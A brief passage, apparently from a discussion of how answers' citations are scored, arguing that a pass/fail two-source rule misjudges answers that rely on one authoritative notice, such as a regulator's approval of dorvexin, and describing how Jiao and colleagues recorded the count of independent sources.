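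But their measure is pass/fail, so two origins count the same as five. It also penalizes some of the best citations. An answer that cites only the regulator's notice for dorvexin's approval would fail for lack of a second source, although a second source would add almost nothing. Jiao and colleagues had a related problem because their original labels didn't cover a single sound source repeated by other pages. They added the number of independent sources to the record, so a reader can see when there is only one and decide whether that is enough.
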